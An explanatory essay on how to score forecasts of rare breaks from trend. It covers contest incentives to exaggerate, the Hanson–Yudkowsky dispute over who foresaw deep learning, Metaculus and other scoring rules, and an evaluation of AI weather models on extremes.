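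For breaks, this means collecting every break a person predicted and counting how many happened. Wild forecasters do badly on this test because it includes their false alarms. Lerch and colleagues favour another remedy, proper scores that emphasize extreme values. In their simulation, these scores put the perfect forecaster back in first place. Both remedies require the failed forecasts as well as the successful ones, and public forecasters often don't keep a complete list.

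### Contests with a single prize

Forecasting contests do record every forecast, but a prize for the top score gives people a reason to exaggerate. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, but this may not give them the best chance of winning. Lichtendahl and Winkler showed in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007) that somebody who wants to beat a rival should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 100% than they believe.

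*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simple case in which two people forecast one yes-or-no event and the one with the better Brier score wins, with ties broken at random. Suppose one person knows which answer is 80% likely to be right, and the other has no idea. The informed person's best strategy is to claim certainty. If the uninformed person honestly says 50%, they win only when the less likely answer is right, which is 20% of the time.

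The uninformed person can win more often by picking an answer at random and claiming to be certain of it. Half the time they pick the same answer as their rival, and they win half of those ties. Otherwise they pick the opposite answer, which is right 20% of the time. Their chance of winning rises from 20% to 35%, although their expected Brier score worsens from 0.25 to 0.5.

A forecaster in the lead has the opposite incentive, to be cautious. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes a 2010 World Cup forecasting tournament in York's mathematics department. MacKay was ahead with a few games left and switched to more cautious probabilities to protect the lead. These turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers' probabilities. The runner-up had been basing forecasts on bookmakers' odds throughout, so there was now little chance of the gap between them closing.

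Monroe and colleagues prove that even a large number of questions does not make contestants roughly honest when one is much better than the others, contrary to what many organisers have assumed. Suppose a contestant knows which answer to each question has a 90% chance of being right, and every rival says 50%. If the contestant honestly says 90%, they win when more than 70% of the likely answers are right. If they say 70% instead, they need only more than 60%. With 32 questions, saying 70% cuts their chance of losing from about one in 1,200 to less than one in 100,000. The gain is tiny, but a contestant who cares only about winning still does better by saying 70%.

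Some of the boldness in a contest forecast may come from competing for the prize, so these forecasts are unreliable evidence of what people believe unless readers allow for the incentives. Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that exaggeration can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident.

### Why the winner is seldom the best

Luck can put a less accurate forecaster first even if nobody exaggerates on purpose. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions. The contestants' typical errors in estimating the true probabilities ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner most often ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the very best forecasters never won.

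Aldous explains this with an example in which every event has a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% each time and scores 25 over 100 questions, where lower is better. A less accurate contestant who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected score of 26, with a standard deviation of 0.98, and so has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. With 20 such contestants, there is about a 96% chance that at least one beats the perfect forecaster.

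The scoring rule works well for comparing two people. In Aldous's model, a contestant whose typical error is five percentage points smaller than a rival's has about a 75% chance of getting the better score. The top score in a crowd is less reliable evidence of skill. The most accurate contestants make almost the same forecasts and so get almost the same score, while the less accurate ones vary more, and a few of them get very lucky. AI Digest's survey of 421 people about AI progress in 2025 had only about ten settled questions, so luck probably affected its top places even more.

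The size of the effect depends on the model. When Aldous gave even the best contestants a typical error of 15 points instead of 0, the more accurate contestants were more likely to win, though they still won less often than one might guess. He also assumed that people's errors were independent, whereas real forecasters see the same evidence and tend to make the same mistakes. Superforecasters, whom researchers selected for top scores, remained accurate over hundreds of later questions. Tournaments can identify skill, but winning once is much weaker evidence of it than doing well repeatedly.

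Sempere and Lawsen found that Metaculus tournaments gave people an incentive to distort their probabilities to reach the prize places. Organisers can reduce the incentive to exaggerate. MacKay recommends collecting all the forecasts in advance, so that nobody can react to the standings, and making any bonus proportional to the score. Krause and colleagues (2021) designed a single-prize contest that makes honesty the best strategy and gives the most accurate forecaster a better chance of winning than anyone else, though in a large field that chance could still be small.

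### Bold forecasters who do have skill

Denrell and Fang's argument is about forecasters whom people notice because of a hit, and it doesn't show that every bold forecaster lacks skill. Suppose 5 of the 20 wild forecasters are insightful. Like the other 15, they call 40% of breaks, but they raise false alarms in only 2% of ordinary cases. After a break, the correct callers are on average 4 careful, 6 wild and 2 insightful forecasters.

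Insightful and wild forecasters both call 40% of breaks, so more hits would not help a reader tell them apart. The ratio would stay at three wild forecasters to one insightful one. Ten ordinary cases without a false alarm would change it to about 45 insightful forecasters for every wild one.

The insightful forecasters are arguably the most useful of the three groups. If breaks occur in 5% of cases, their calls are right 51% of the time, compared with 57% for the careful forecasters, but they catch eight times as many breaks. A reader who dismissed everyone with a famous hit, such as an early bet on deep learning, would dismiss the insightful forecasters along with the wild ones.

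Denrell goes further in the interview, saying that successful bold predictions don't signal competence at all and that even two are more likely to be a fluke. That holds where wild forecasters greatly outnumber insightful ones, as they may in interest-rate forecasting, but it is less clearly true where there is a strong trend to follow, as there was for AI benchmarks and revenue. Denrell does call Nate Silver a good predictor. Silver correctly predicted the result in all 50 states in the 2012 US presidential election, but Denrell points out that he was mostly saying what others were saying, with more precision.

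## The dispute over who foresaw the rise of deep learning

Readers can count a bold forecaster's false alarms only if the claims were clear enough to be proved wrong, and many of the best-known claims about AI were not. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated the future of AI on a blog with Yudkowsky, who later made the Olympiad bet with Christiano. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript. Deep learning took off in 2012, and people still argue about which of the two came closer to foreseeing it.

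The argument intensified when Jotto999 (2022) objected in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that Yudkowsky was taking credit for forecasts nobody could score. The post drew more than 100 comments, including some from Yudkowsky and Christiano.

### What Hanson and Yudkowsky argued

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind, which they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought this was likely at some point and would take weeks or hours, not years. Hanson doubted it. He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which makes tools for improving its own tools and keeps the results to itself until it can take over most industries. He then asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

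The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better and better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and did not take over the world. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that human brains had taken over the world. He thought Engelbart's team hadn't, partly because its improvements didn't lead to further improvements quickly enough.

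No AI has yet done what Yudkowsky described, so the main question is still open. The dispute about deep learning is over other claims the two men made while debating that question.

### Hand-coded knowledge or raw text

Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff enter commonsense facts into a database by hand. He expected AIs that could use Cyc to arrive well before AIs that could use ordinary human writing, because the database is more structured. One reader of his blog asked whether anyone really imagined an AI ignoring such databases and going straight to Wikipedia, scanned books and the open web, which is almost exactly what language models did.

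Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He suggested replacing every English word in such a system with a meaningless label and seeing what knowledge remained. He expected Cyc to have a little mathematics left and nothing about the real world.

Zack Davis, commenting on Jotto999's post, says language models pretty clearly falsified Hanson's forecast. He quotes Hanson as calling it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could create human-level intelligence.

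Hanson's reasons for liking Cyc are easier to defend. He thought AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, and that researchers overrated clever designs. Today's language models owe much of their ability to the huge amount of human writing in their training data. Yudkowsky dismissed people's accumulated skills as "crap" in 2017, after AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without studying any human games. Hanson answered that a program for one game was very weak evidence. The success of language models therefore counts against Hanson's view of how AIs would get their knowledge, but somewhat supports his view that they would need a lot of it.

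### General methods or many special modules

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports his view that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. Yudkowsky thought that about ten insights, or perhaps only one or two important ones, separated the AI of the time from human-level AI. Since then, researchers have used one kind of neural network, the transformer, for text, speech and images, which looks more like Yudkowsky's view.

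Yudkowsky later said that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own had been. He was surprised by how simple a system could be and still handle many kinds of task. So he was closer than Hanson, but he didn't foresee such systems. Suppose Hanson would have given them a 5% chance. If Yudkowsky would have given them 20%, he deserves a lead of 2 bits, but if he would have given them only 6%, his lead shrinks to 0.26 bits. Nobody else knows which figure is closer to the one he would have given, and Yudkowsky may not know either.

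Relying on memory is a problem here too. Yudkowsky recalled telling Hanson that people can design cars without a special brain region for it, which hinted that one design could cover many fields. A reviewer on LessWrong, the forum where much of this argument took place, searched the text of the debate and couldn't find the remark. The reviewer did find Yudkowsky saying that an AI as good as people at biology research would also be able to learn many other jobs. That claim is about the range of an AI's abilities and doesn't address whether the AI would be simple.

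Hanson did better on whether AI projects would end up with similar designs. Yudkowsky saw a great variety of designs in 2008 and thought this would make it hard for AIs to share what they had learned, so each project's gains would stay within it. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they have in many other technologies, and sharing to become easier. Researchers later converged on the transformer, and an improvement to it can help every company that uses it.

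The reviewer gave Hanson the point about sharing knowledge as well. Two readers said they would have given it to Yudkowsky, because companies mostly train new models from scratch and two language models can't easily pool what they know. The reviewer was thinking of how people adapt a network trained for one task to another. All three had much the same facts, but the debate had never defined "sharing".

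### Small teams or giant projects

Yudkowsky consistently considered good algorithms more important than computing power. He estimated that a mind about as smart as a human could probably run on a 2008 desktop computer, and maybe even on one from 1996. Hanson thought AI succeeded when hardware became cheap enough for researchers to run old methods with more computing power. His view is a fair description of how deep learning began. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in 2012, was a large network trained on graphics processors, and later systems used far more computing power.

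In Yudkowsky's defence, he was estimating what a well-designed mind would need, which may be much less than researchers need to find the design. But nobody can refute such a claim by building something larger, so it deserves little credit as a forecast.

Yudkowsky had imagined a handful of people building an AI that took over the world, and Christiano considers this one of the foundational claims on which Yudkowsky looks bad. In 2022 Christiano wrote that AI projects had become billion-dollar efforts and that nine people building such an AI looked even more improbable than it had in 2008.

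Oliver Habryka, who works on LessWrong, replied that OpenAI had only about 30 staff when it released the language model GPT-2, and perhaps 60 when it released GPT-3. Christiano thought fewer than ten people had probably built each model, but pointed out that neither was close to taking over the world. Ten months later, Davis counted 290 names on GPT-4's contributor list. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view, though he still thought many small groups were less than a year behind the leaders.

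### Who came off better?

Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that his predictions had been better than Hanson's. Yudkowsky's best argument is about the importance of AI itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, recalls that people who disagreed with Yudkowsky a decade earlier mostly thought human-level AI would never come, would never matter or was 50 to 100 years away. Hanson also thought it slightly more likely that scanned copies of human brains running on computers would come first, which now looks very unlikely.

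Hanson's own timeline was about 300 years. He had asked researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability in the past 20 years, and one who studied reasoning by analogy answered 5%. At that rate, the field would take 400 years in total to reach human ability. In 2022, Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten puzzles of the kind this researcher had studied, and it got nine right.

The LessWrong reviewer nevertheless put Hanson slightly ahead on the specific claims, mainly because of his claims about computing power and the sharing of improvements, but added that someone who gave Cyc a lot of weight could call it a draw. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's view in 2008 was better overall and that Yudkowsky was unusually good on general methods. He still saw no clear advantage for Yudkowsky, because some of Yudkowsky's equally important claims looked quite bad.

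The reviewer asked whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened. This amounts to a likelihood ratio in which the reader makes up both probabilities. The table uses invented probabilities to show what Hanson and Yudkowsky could have written down in 2008 instead.

| Question about the most capable AI of 2023 | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Answer | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will most of its knowledge come from a hand-built database? | 60% | 10% | No | Yudkowsky, 1.17 bits |
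| Will fewer than 20 people have built it? | 10% | 40% | No | Hanson, 0.58 bits |
| Will its training have cost less than $1 million? | 20% | 50% | No | Hanson, 0.68 bits |

With these numbers, Hanson finishes 0.09 bits ahead, which is practically a tie. If he had given the database 80% instead of 60%, Yudkowsky would have won by 0.91 bits. Either probability fits Hanson's praise for Cyc, so readers can agree about every passage in the debate and still disagree about who won.

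Yudkowsky named two other people who had made correct bold predictions. Hassabis had predicted that deep learning would work at all, and later that DeepMind could master Go. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, had predicted that making language models larger would keep improving them, when others expected the gains to run out. Yudkowsky thought Amodei deserved credit because he had said so clearly in advance.

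Both men also acted on their beliefs, which makes their predictions more credible than a pundit's. But we can't tell from their actions how likely they thought success was. A project with a 10% chance of success is worth starting if success would be worth 20 times the effort. Yudkowsky also picked these examples after they had succeeded. A fair test would include researchers who were just as confident about methods that failed.

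### Yudkowsky's earlier predictions

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who has studied the history of arguments about AI risk, argued against relying on Yudkowsky's judgement. He said that Yudkowsky had held dramatic, confident beliefs about technology at each stage of his career, and that the older ones had turned out to be wrong. In his late teens and early twenties, for example, Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was likely to kill everyone within a decade.

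Some readers objected that everyone's youthful writing contains mistakes. Garfinkel replied that few young people start an organisation and devote years of work to such a belief, and that the old prediction closely resembles Yudkowsky's current one about AI. That makes the old prediction more relevant than an ordinary youthful error. But Garfinkel had chosen the examples because they were bad, as he said at the time. He later admitted that he should have explained how he found them, and that he hadn't done enough to show how much less people should rely on Yudkowsky because of them.

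One critic argued that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record. Cautious researchers may have no famous failures only because they never made a large claim. This is a good reason to read Yudkowsky's arguments, but a weaker one to adopt his probabilities. Someone who is 99.99% sure that AI will kill everyone should expect work against deadly pandemics to save humanity in at most one case in 10,000, while someone who is 50% sure should expect it to do so in up to half of cases. People who rely on someone's forecasts to decide what to work on therefore need to know whether that person tends to exaggerate.

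### What counts as a track record?

Jotto999 compares Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning of trouble, says that nobody can predict recessions, and takes credit whenever the market falls. Jotto999 argues that people who want a forecaster's prestige must record their forecasts in advance, make them clear enough for others to agree on whether they came true, attach probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out luck and cherry-picking.

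Yudkowsky's mockery of Metaculus set off the complaint. In April 2022 its users' median date for a weak form of general AI moved about five years closer. Yudkowsky, who said the news hadn't changed his own view, asked what the forecast would look like in three more years. The forecast moved by about as much again the next month. Yudkowsky told Jotto999 that his question had implied a further move within three years, and claimed it as a successful prediction.

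Another commenter, Eli Tyre, pointed out that if the date hadn't changed, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. The forecast he claimed was also easy to get right. Metaculus's date went from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 in September and later back to 2038, so it moved by at least five years in both directions. Anyone who predicted that the date would move five years closer to the present within three years had a good chance of being right, whatever they thought about AI.

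Yudkowsky said he avoided naming years because he feared his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions. He would say only that his behaviour seemed to imply a median well before 2050. Jotto999 answered that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that someone who is very unsure can give a very wide range. This reply is strong because even a wide range would have let readers compare him with the forecasters he was mocking.

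Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, objected that Jotto999 was applying an uneven standard. Jotto999 had denied that Yudkowsky's successes were a track record, but had then shared Garfinkel's criticism, which relied on equally unscored statements. Jotto999 replied that it is reasonable to point out a pundit's apparent errors even when nobody can score them, and that Yudkowsky had invited such criticism by claiming to anticipate events well.

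Bensinger also thought the standard excluded most of what people know about each other's judgement. Linus Pauling did brilliant work in chemistry but made bad arguments for huge doses of vitamin C. Both tell us something about his judgement, though neither was a probability forecast. Bensinger estimated that even 100 forecasts of AI test scores from each leading thinker would provide only 1% to 10% of the evidence about whose reasoning on human-level AI to trust.

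Bensinger is right that unscored statements are evidence, but counting them doesn't help Yudkowsky much, because his record then includes the prediction about nanotechnology as well as the success over Cyc. Without them, he had almost no record in 2022 beyond a few bets, and a public registry listed two that he had lost and none that he had won. Neither standard supports his criticism of Metaculus, whose users had stated their probabilities and could lose points for them.

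### Views that agree until the break

Better record-keeping would not have settled the whole dispute, because people with rival views of the future can make the same predictions for years. In the 2021 exchange that led to the Olympiad bet, Yudkowsky described his story as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply". In Christiano's story, smooth growth continues until it transforms or ends the world. Yudkowsky said both of them would therefore forecast the next few years by extending straight lines.

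If that is true, ordinary events don't favor either view. Suppose both men give a 90% chance to each of ten trends continuing. The likelihood ratio is 1 for every question, so neither man's score improves relative to the other's, however many of the trends continue.

Christiano accepted this but said it applied to both of them. If they agreed about the next five years, Yudkowsky shouldn't say afterwards that the world had gone as he expected. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky was already doing this by citing AlphaGo and the transformer as surprises for people who believed in gradual progress. Yudkowsky can't count such events as evidence for his view while also saying that it makes no distinctive predictions about them.

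Yudkowsky, for his part, reasonably complained that after any sudden advance, somebody can find a measure that was rising smoothly all along, so believers in gradual progress never have to admit surprise. He wanted Christiano to write down what he expected over the next five years, whether or not anyone disagreed. Christiano was willing to name trends in advance, but thought his forecasts would mean little without a rival's to compare them with.

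He suggested a way to get one. If Yudkowsky thought that surprising things happened often, he could give several of them a 20% chance each, while Christiano gave them 5%. After five such questions with no surprises, Christiano would lead by 1.24 bits. With one surprise, Yudkowsky would lead by 1.01 bits. If the true chance was 5%, it would take about 25 independent questions, on average, for the results to favor Christiano's forecasts over Yudkowsky's by ten to one.

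This would test whether trends break more often than Christiano thinks, which is only part of the disagreement. Yudkowsky could be wrong about how often ordinary trends break and still be right that the most important one will. Christiano said that his view of advanced AI rested on beliefs that also affected his near-term forecasts. If Yudkowsky's view didn't rest on such beliefs, he could claim no credit for it from near-term events, but they wouldn't count against it either.

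### What they could have written down in 2021

Christiano listed several subjects on which he expected to make better predictions, including future spending on AI, the size of the field, where AI profits would come from and how far DeepMind was ahead of its rivals. Yudkowsky cared less about money than about what AI could do. They leaned different ways on one commercial question, though neither gave a probability. Christiano would have been surprised if romantic chatbots earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion, while Yudkowsky guessed that the chatbots would reach $1 billion before cars could drive themselves freely.

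A commenter who reread part of the exchange after the 2025 Olympiad thought Christiano looked mildly better, because he had predicted more revenue and investment before human-level AI and a smoother improvement in coding. The commenter found this hard to judge, though, because Yudkowsky had mostly avoided confident predictions. Other questions might have favoured Yudkowsky. For example, AI companies' revenue grew much faster than trend in 2025, and someone who expects frequent breaks from trend should have given that a higher probability than Christiano did.

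The most useful questions would have been about the order of events. Yudkowsky suggested that large increases in economic output would be an early sign of Christiano's future, and rapid success at the Olympiad an early sign of his own. They could have asked whether AI companies' revenue would pass 1% of world output before an AI could do all of AI research alone. If Christiano had said 90% and Yudkowsky 50%, Christiano would outscore Yudkowsky by 0.85 bits if the revenue came first, and Yudkowsky would outscore Christiano by 2.32 bits if the AI researcher did. Either result could arrive while there was still time to use it, but a forecast that AI would kill everyone could only be confirmed too late.

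## Scoring methods that credit a correct forecast of a break

Two people who give probabilities for the same questions can still disagree about who did better if they prefer different scoring methods. The table applies six methods to the earlier example of 100 possible breaks, of which five happen. The rock's forecast is always 0%, and the base-rate forecaster's is always 5%. The informed forecaster gives 50% to eight possible breaks, of which four happen, and the reckless forecaster gives 50% to 20, of which two happen.

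| Forecaster | Skill | Baseline score | Peer score | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate | Cost to a decision-maker | Wealth after betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | −0.05 | +50 | −15 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Base-rate | 0 | +71 | +4 | 0 | 50 | 1 |
| Informed | 0.37 | +84 | +16 | 0.76 | 18 | about 6,500 |
| Reckless | −0.66 | +61 | −5 | 0.21 | 50 | 0.001 |

Lower is better for cost, and higher is better for everything else. The informed forecaster comes first under every method, but the order of the other three changes. The reckless forecaster comes second when judged by hits and false alarms.

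### Skill relative to the base rate

A skill score measures how much of the base-rate forecaster's error someone has removed:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / Brier score of the base-rate forecast)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and anyone who does worse than always forecasting the base rate gets a negative score. The informed forecaster's skill is 1 − 0.0299/0.0475 = 0.37.

If evaluators fix the base rate in advance, the skill score is strictly proper, because it only rescales the Brier score. But they have to estimate the base rate accurately. If they had assumed that 20% of the breaks would happen, the reference score would have been 0.07, and the rock would have earned a skill score of 0.29 even though its forecasts use no information.

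Evaluators can avoid guessing the base rate by calculating it afterwards from the same questions, but forecasters can then gain by understating the probability of breaks. Suppose a forecaster thinks that either 2% or 8% of the breaks on a list will happen, considers the two equally likely, and can't tell the breaks apart. The honest forecast is 5% for each. But errors count for more if few breaks happen, because the evaluators then divide by a smaller number, so the forecaster gets the best expected skill by stating 3.3%.

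Scoring different fields against one combined base rate also inflates skill scores. Suppose 1% of possible breaks happen in one field and 30% in another. With an equal number of questions from each field, a forecaster who knows only those two rates gets a skill score of 0.16 against the combined rate. Evaluators should use a separate base rate for each field.

### Metaculus's baseline and peer scores

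Metaculus uses two scores derived from the log score. For a yes-or-no question, the baseline score is

baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂(probability given to what happened))

According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecast of 80% scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% always scores zero. The site doesn't accept probabilities below 0.1%, so a forecaster who always predicts no change has to enter 0.1% and loses 897 points on each break instead of an infinite number.

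The baseline score is proper, but it makes every forecaster look good when breaks are rare. All four forecasters have positive averages because they know that most breaks won't happen, which a 50% forecast doesn't reflect. The reckless forecaster's +61 is positive but still worse than the base-rate forecaster's +71.

If a site adds up such scores, people can also climb the rankings by answering many easy questions. Metaculus's older points had a similar problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports an objection from two bloggers, including Mowshowitz, that people could sometimes gain points even if they were as wrong as possible. The points encouraged people to state their real probabilities, but also to answer questions they knew nothing about.

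A forecaster's peer score is 100 times the average difference between their log score and everyone else's, using natural logarithms. It is also proper, because forecasters can't change each other's log scores. The peer scores on any question add up to zero.

The peer score gives a lot of credit for a correct forecast of a break. If everyone else forecasts 2% and one person forecasts 40%, that person gets +300 if the break comes and −49 if it doesn't, and can expect to gain if the true chance is above 14%. If everyone gives the same probability, they all get zero. The informed forecaster's +16 therefore depends on the other forecasters, and would fall to zero if they were equally informed.

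Forecasters on Metaculus can do fairly well by copying the site's combined forecast, which is better than most individuals' forecasts. To discourage this, Metaculus hides the combined forecast at the start of many tournament questions and sometimes gives that period extra weight in scoring.

A correct forecast of a break scores little when the break comes early. Metaculus averages each score over the whole time a question was due to stay open, and if the question resolves early, it counts the remaining time as zero. Suppose the person who said 40% was answering a ten-year question and the break came after one year. The score of +300 would apply to only one of the ten years, so the final score would be +30. If no break had come and nobody had changed their forecast, the final score would have been the full −49.

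Metaculus uses this rule to stop people from improving their scores by timing their forecasts. A question such as "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" can settle early only as a yes. If the site averaged scores only over the time before the answer, people could gain by forecasting nearly 100% at first and lowering their forecast later. But the rule also means that a ten-year question does little to reward someone who correctly predicts a break within the first year. A series of one-year questions would give that person more credit.

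Metaculus awards tournament prizes in proportion to the square of a person's total peer score and pays nothing for a negative total. Squaring encourages people to answer every question, but it also rewards risk. Someone sure of a total of 100 gets a share based on 10,000, while someone with an even chance of 0 or 200 gets a share based on 20,000 on average. Metaculus considers the method essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions, and it sometimes gives closely related questions less weight. Questions about AI breaks are often related, so the incentive to take risks may matter more for them.

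### Hits and false alarms

The hit rate is the share of breaks that a forecaster predicted, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-breaks that the forecaster predicted as breaks. In 1884, in response to Finley's tornado forecasts, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed scoring forecasts by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate. Finley predicted 28 of 51 tornadoes and raised 72 false alarms in the 2,752 other cases, so his score is 0.55 − 0.03 = 0.52, while always forecasting "no tornado" would score zero.

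If a probability of 50% or more counts as predicting a break, the informed forecaster has a hit rate of 4/5 and a false-alarm rate of 4/95, a difference of 0.76. The reckless forecaster scores 2/5 − 18/95 = 0.21, higher than both the rock and the base-rate forecaster.

This measure solves the rock's problem, but it isn't proper and it encourages people to predict too many breaks. With five breaks and 95 non-breaks, each hit adds 1/5 and each false alarm subtracts only 1/95, so one hit makes up for 19 false alarms. A forecaster can therefore expect to gain by predicting any break with a probability above the 5% base rate. Only two of the reckless forecaster's 20 predicted breaks happened, but that 10% rate was high enough for the predictions to raise the forecaster's score.

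A forecaster's hit rate and false-alarm rate also depend on how willing they are to raise an alarm. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates this willingness from the ability to tell breaks from non-breaks. Lowering the threshold for an alarm produces more hits but also more false alarms. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each threshold gives a curve, which is higher for a more able forecaster.

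Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, drew rough curves of hit rate against false-alarm rate for superforecasters and ordinary forecasters. At a hit rate of 50%, the false-alarm rate is 16% for superforecasters and 31% for ordinary forecasters. Raising the hit rate to 84% raises the false-alarm rates to 50% and 67%, respectively.

Those curves are for questions with base rates between 10% and 90%. If superforecasters did equally well where only five events in 100 happen, then with a false-alarm rate of 16% they would catch 2.5 of the five and raise about 15 false alarms, so about one alarm in seven would be right. The informed forecaster in the example catches 80% of events, and half of that forecaster's alarms are right. The curves suggest that real people do much worse, so real differences in skill will be harder to detect than the example implies.

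The measure has another weakness when events become very rare. Even a forecaster who raises far more false alarms than hits has a false-alarm rate close to zero, so the difference is little more than the hit rate. Tetlock and colleagues point to two alternatives by Ferro and Stephenson, who argue that these work better for rare events and are harder to game. The simpler one, the extremal dependence index, is

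(ln *F* − ln *H*) / (ln *F* + ln *H*)

where *H* is the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate. It is zero for someone who guesses at random and 1 for someone who catches every event with some false alarms. The informed forecaster gets 0.87 and the reckless one 0.29. The rock has no score, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

### Giving more weight to large changes

Many breaks are large changes in a quantity, and a yes-or-no question hides how large the change was. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, proposed weighted versions of the CRPS, the score that takes distance into account. With a list of thresholds *z*, such a score is

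weighted CRPS = sum over *z* of *w*(*z*) × (*F*(*z*) − *H*(*z*))²

*F*(*z*) is the stated probability that the quantity will be at most *z*, and *H*(*z*) is 1 if the quantity turns out to be at most *z* and 0 otherwise. The weight *w*(*z*) can be large in the range where breaks lie and zero elsewhere. Because the weight depends only on the threshold, the same thresholds count whether or not a break occurs. This keeps the rule proper, unlike scoring only the extreme outcomes.

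Suppose evaluators score forecasts only on whether AI's time horizon passes 40 hours and whether it passes 80. Farah gives these a 5% and a 1% chance, while George gives them 30% and 20%. If the horizon reaches 90 hours, Farah scores 0.95² + 0.99² = 1.88 and George scores 0.7² + 0.8² = 1.13, where lower is better. If it reaches only 18 hours, George's false alarm results in a worse score, 0.13 compared with Farah's 0.003. If the horizon will either stay below 40 hours or pass 80, George does better on average when the chance of passing 80 is above about 14%.

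This method changes nothing for the 100 yes-or-no questions. Each has a single threshold, so the weighted score is the Brier score multiplied by a constant.

Lerch and colleagues applied a weighted CRPS to the simulation in which the extremist adds 2.5 to every forecast. The score counted only thresholds in the top 5% of the range of outcomes, and lower was better. The extremist scored 0.575, the perfect forecaster 0.018 and the forecaster who knew only the long-run distribution 0.019. The extremist did far worse than the other two, but the score barely separated the perfect forecaster from the one who knew nothing about individual cases.

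Some other weighted rules are proper but still fail to penalize forecasters who always predict a break. The conditional likelihood score can be set up to measure only how a forecaster divided probability among breaks of different sizes, given that a break came. Someone who gives a break a 99% chance every time then gets the same score as someone who gives it 1%, as long as they agree on the relative probabilities of the sizes. The censored likelihood score fixes this by also scoring the total probability of no break.

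Weighting can also make it harder to tell which forecaster is better. When one of two forecasters is exactly right, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that the most powerful test uses the likelihood ratio, which is closely related to the ordinary log score. In one of Lerch and colleagues' simulations, a test based on that score was much more powerful than tests based on weighted scores when the weight was far out in the tail. *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules* finds that censored scores do have an advantage for comparing forecasts within a chosen region, so weighting makes most sense when people don't care how good the forecasts are elsewhere.

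### How the method changes the ranking of weather models

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice matters with real forecasts. The team compared three AI weather models with HRES, a physics-based model that the European weather centre uses. All four models forecast the weather of 2022 up to ten days ahead, and the team looked for record heat, cold and wind, with records defined separately for each place and month.

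When the team scored only cases where a record occurred, HRES generally came first. When they used a squared error weighted towards the record range, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times, and the AI model Aurora generally came first.

HRES raised more false alarms than Aurora but missed fewer records. For every 100 heat records that occurred, HRES predicted 152, of which 53 were right and 99 were false alarms. Aurora predicted only 38, of which 27 were right and 11 were false alarms. Scoring only the records that occurred ignores the false alarms. The weighted error counts a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss when the forecast and the outcome are equally far from the record on opposite sides.

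The team also split the weighted error into miscalibration and discrimination. All four models had fairly similar discrimination, although one AI model, Pangu-Weather, was consistently worst. Most of the gap in error came from miscalibration. HRES and Aurora therefore seem to contain similar information about extremes, but one predicts records too often and the other too rarely. When the team recalibrated the forecasts before scoring them, neither HRES nor the AI models were consistently best.

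AI companies usually train weather models to minimise average error, which encourages cautious forecasts near the middle of the range, like those of forecasters who stay close to the status quo. A score based on squared error may therefore favour the AI models, as the team acknowledges. However, the weather data used as the truth may slightly favour HRES, because they are closely connected to that model.

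### What a wrong forecast costs

A decision-maker may care less about scores than about money or lives. Suppose protecting against a break costs 1, and a break without protection costs 10. Protection is worth buying when the chance of a break is above 1/10.

A decision-maker who trusts the informed forecaster buys protection eight times at a total cost of 8 and loses 10 from one unprotected break, for a total of 18. Someone who trusts the rock never buys protection and loses 50 from five breaks. Someone who trusts the reckless forecaster spends 20 on protection and loses 30 from three unprotected breaks, which also comes to 50.

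The ranking depends on the ratio of the two costs. In the table, protection always costs 1.

| Cost of an unprotected break | Rock | Base-rate | Informed | Reckless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 13 | 35 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 18 | 50 |
| 15 | 75 | 75 | 23 | 65 |
| 50 | 250 | 100 | 58 | 100 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The reckless forecaster is worse than the rock if a break costs 5 and better if it costs 15. If a break costs 200, protection is worth buying even at a 1% chance of a break. People who follow any forecaster except the rock therefore protect against everything, and the informed forecaster's extra knowledge doesn't help them.

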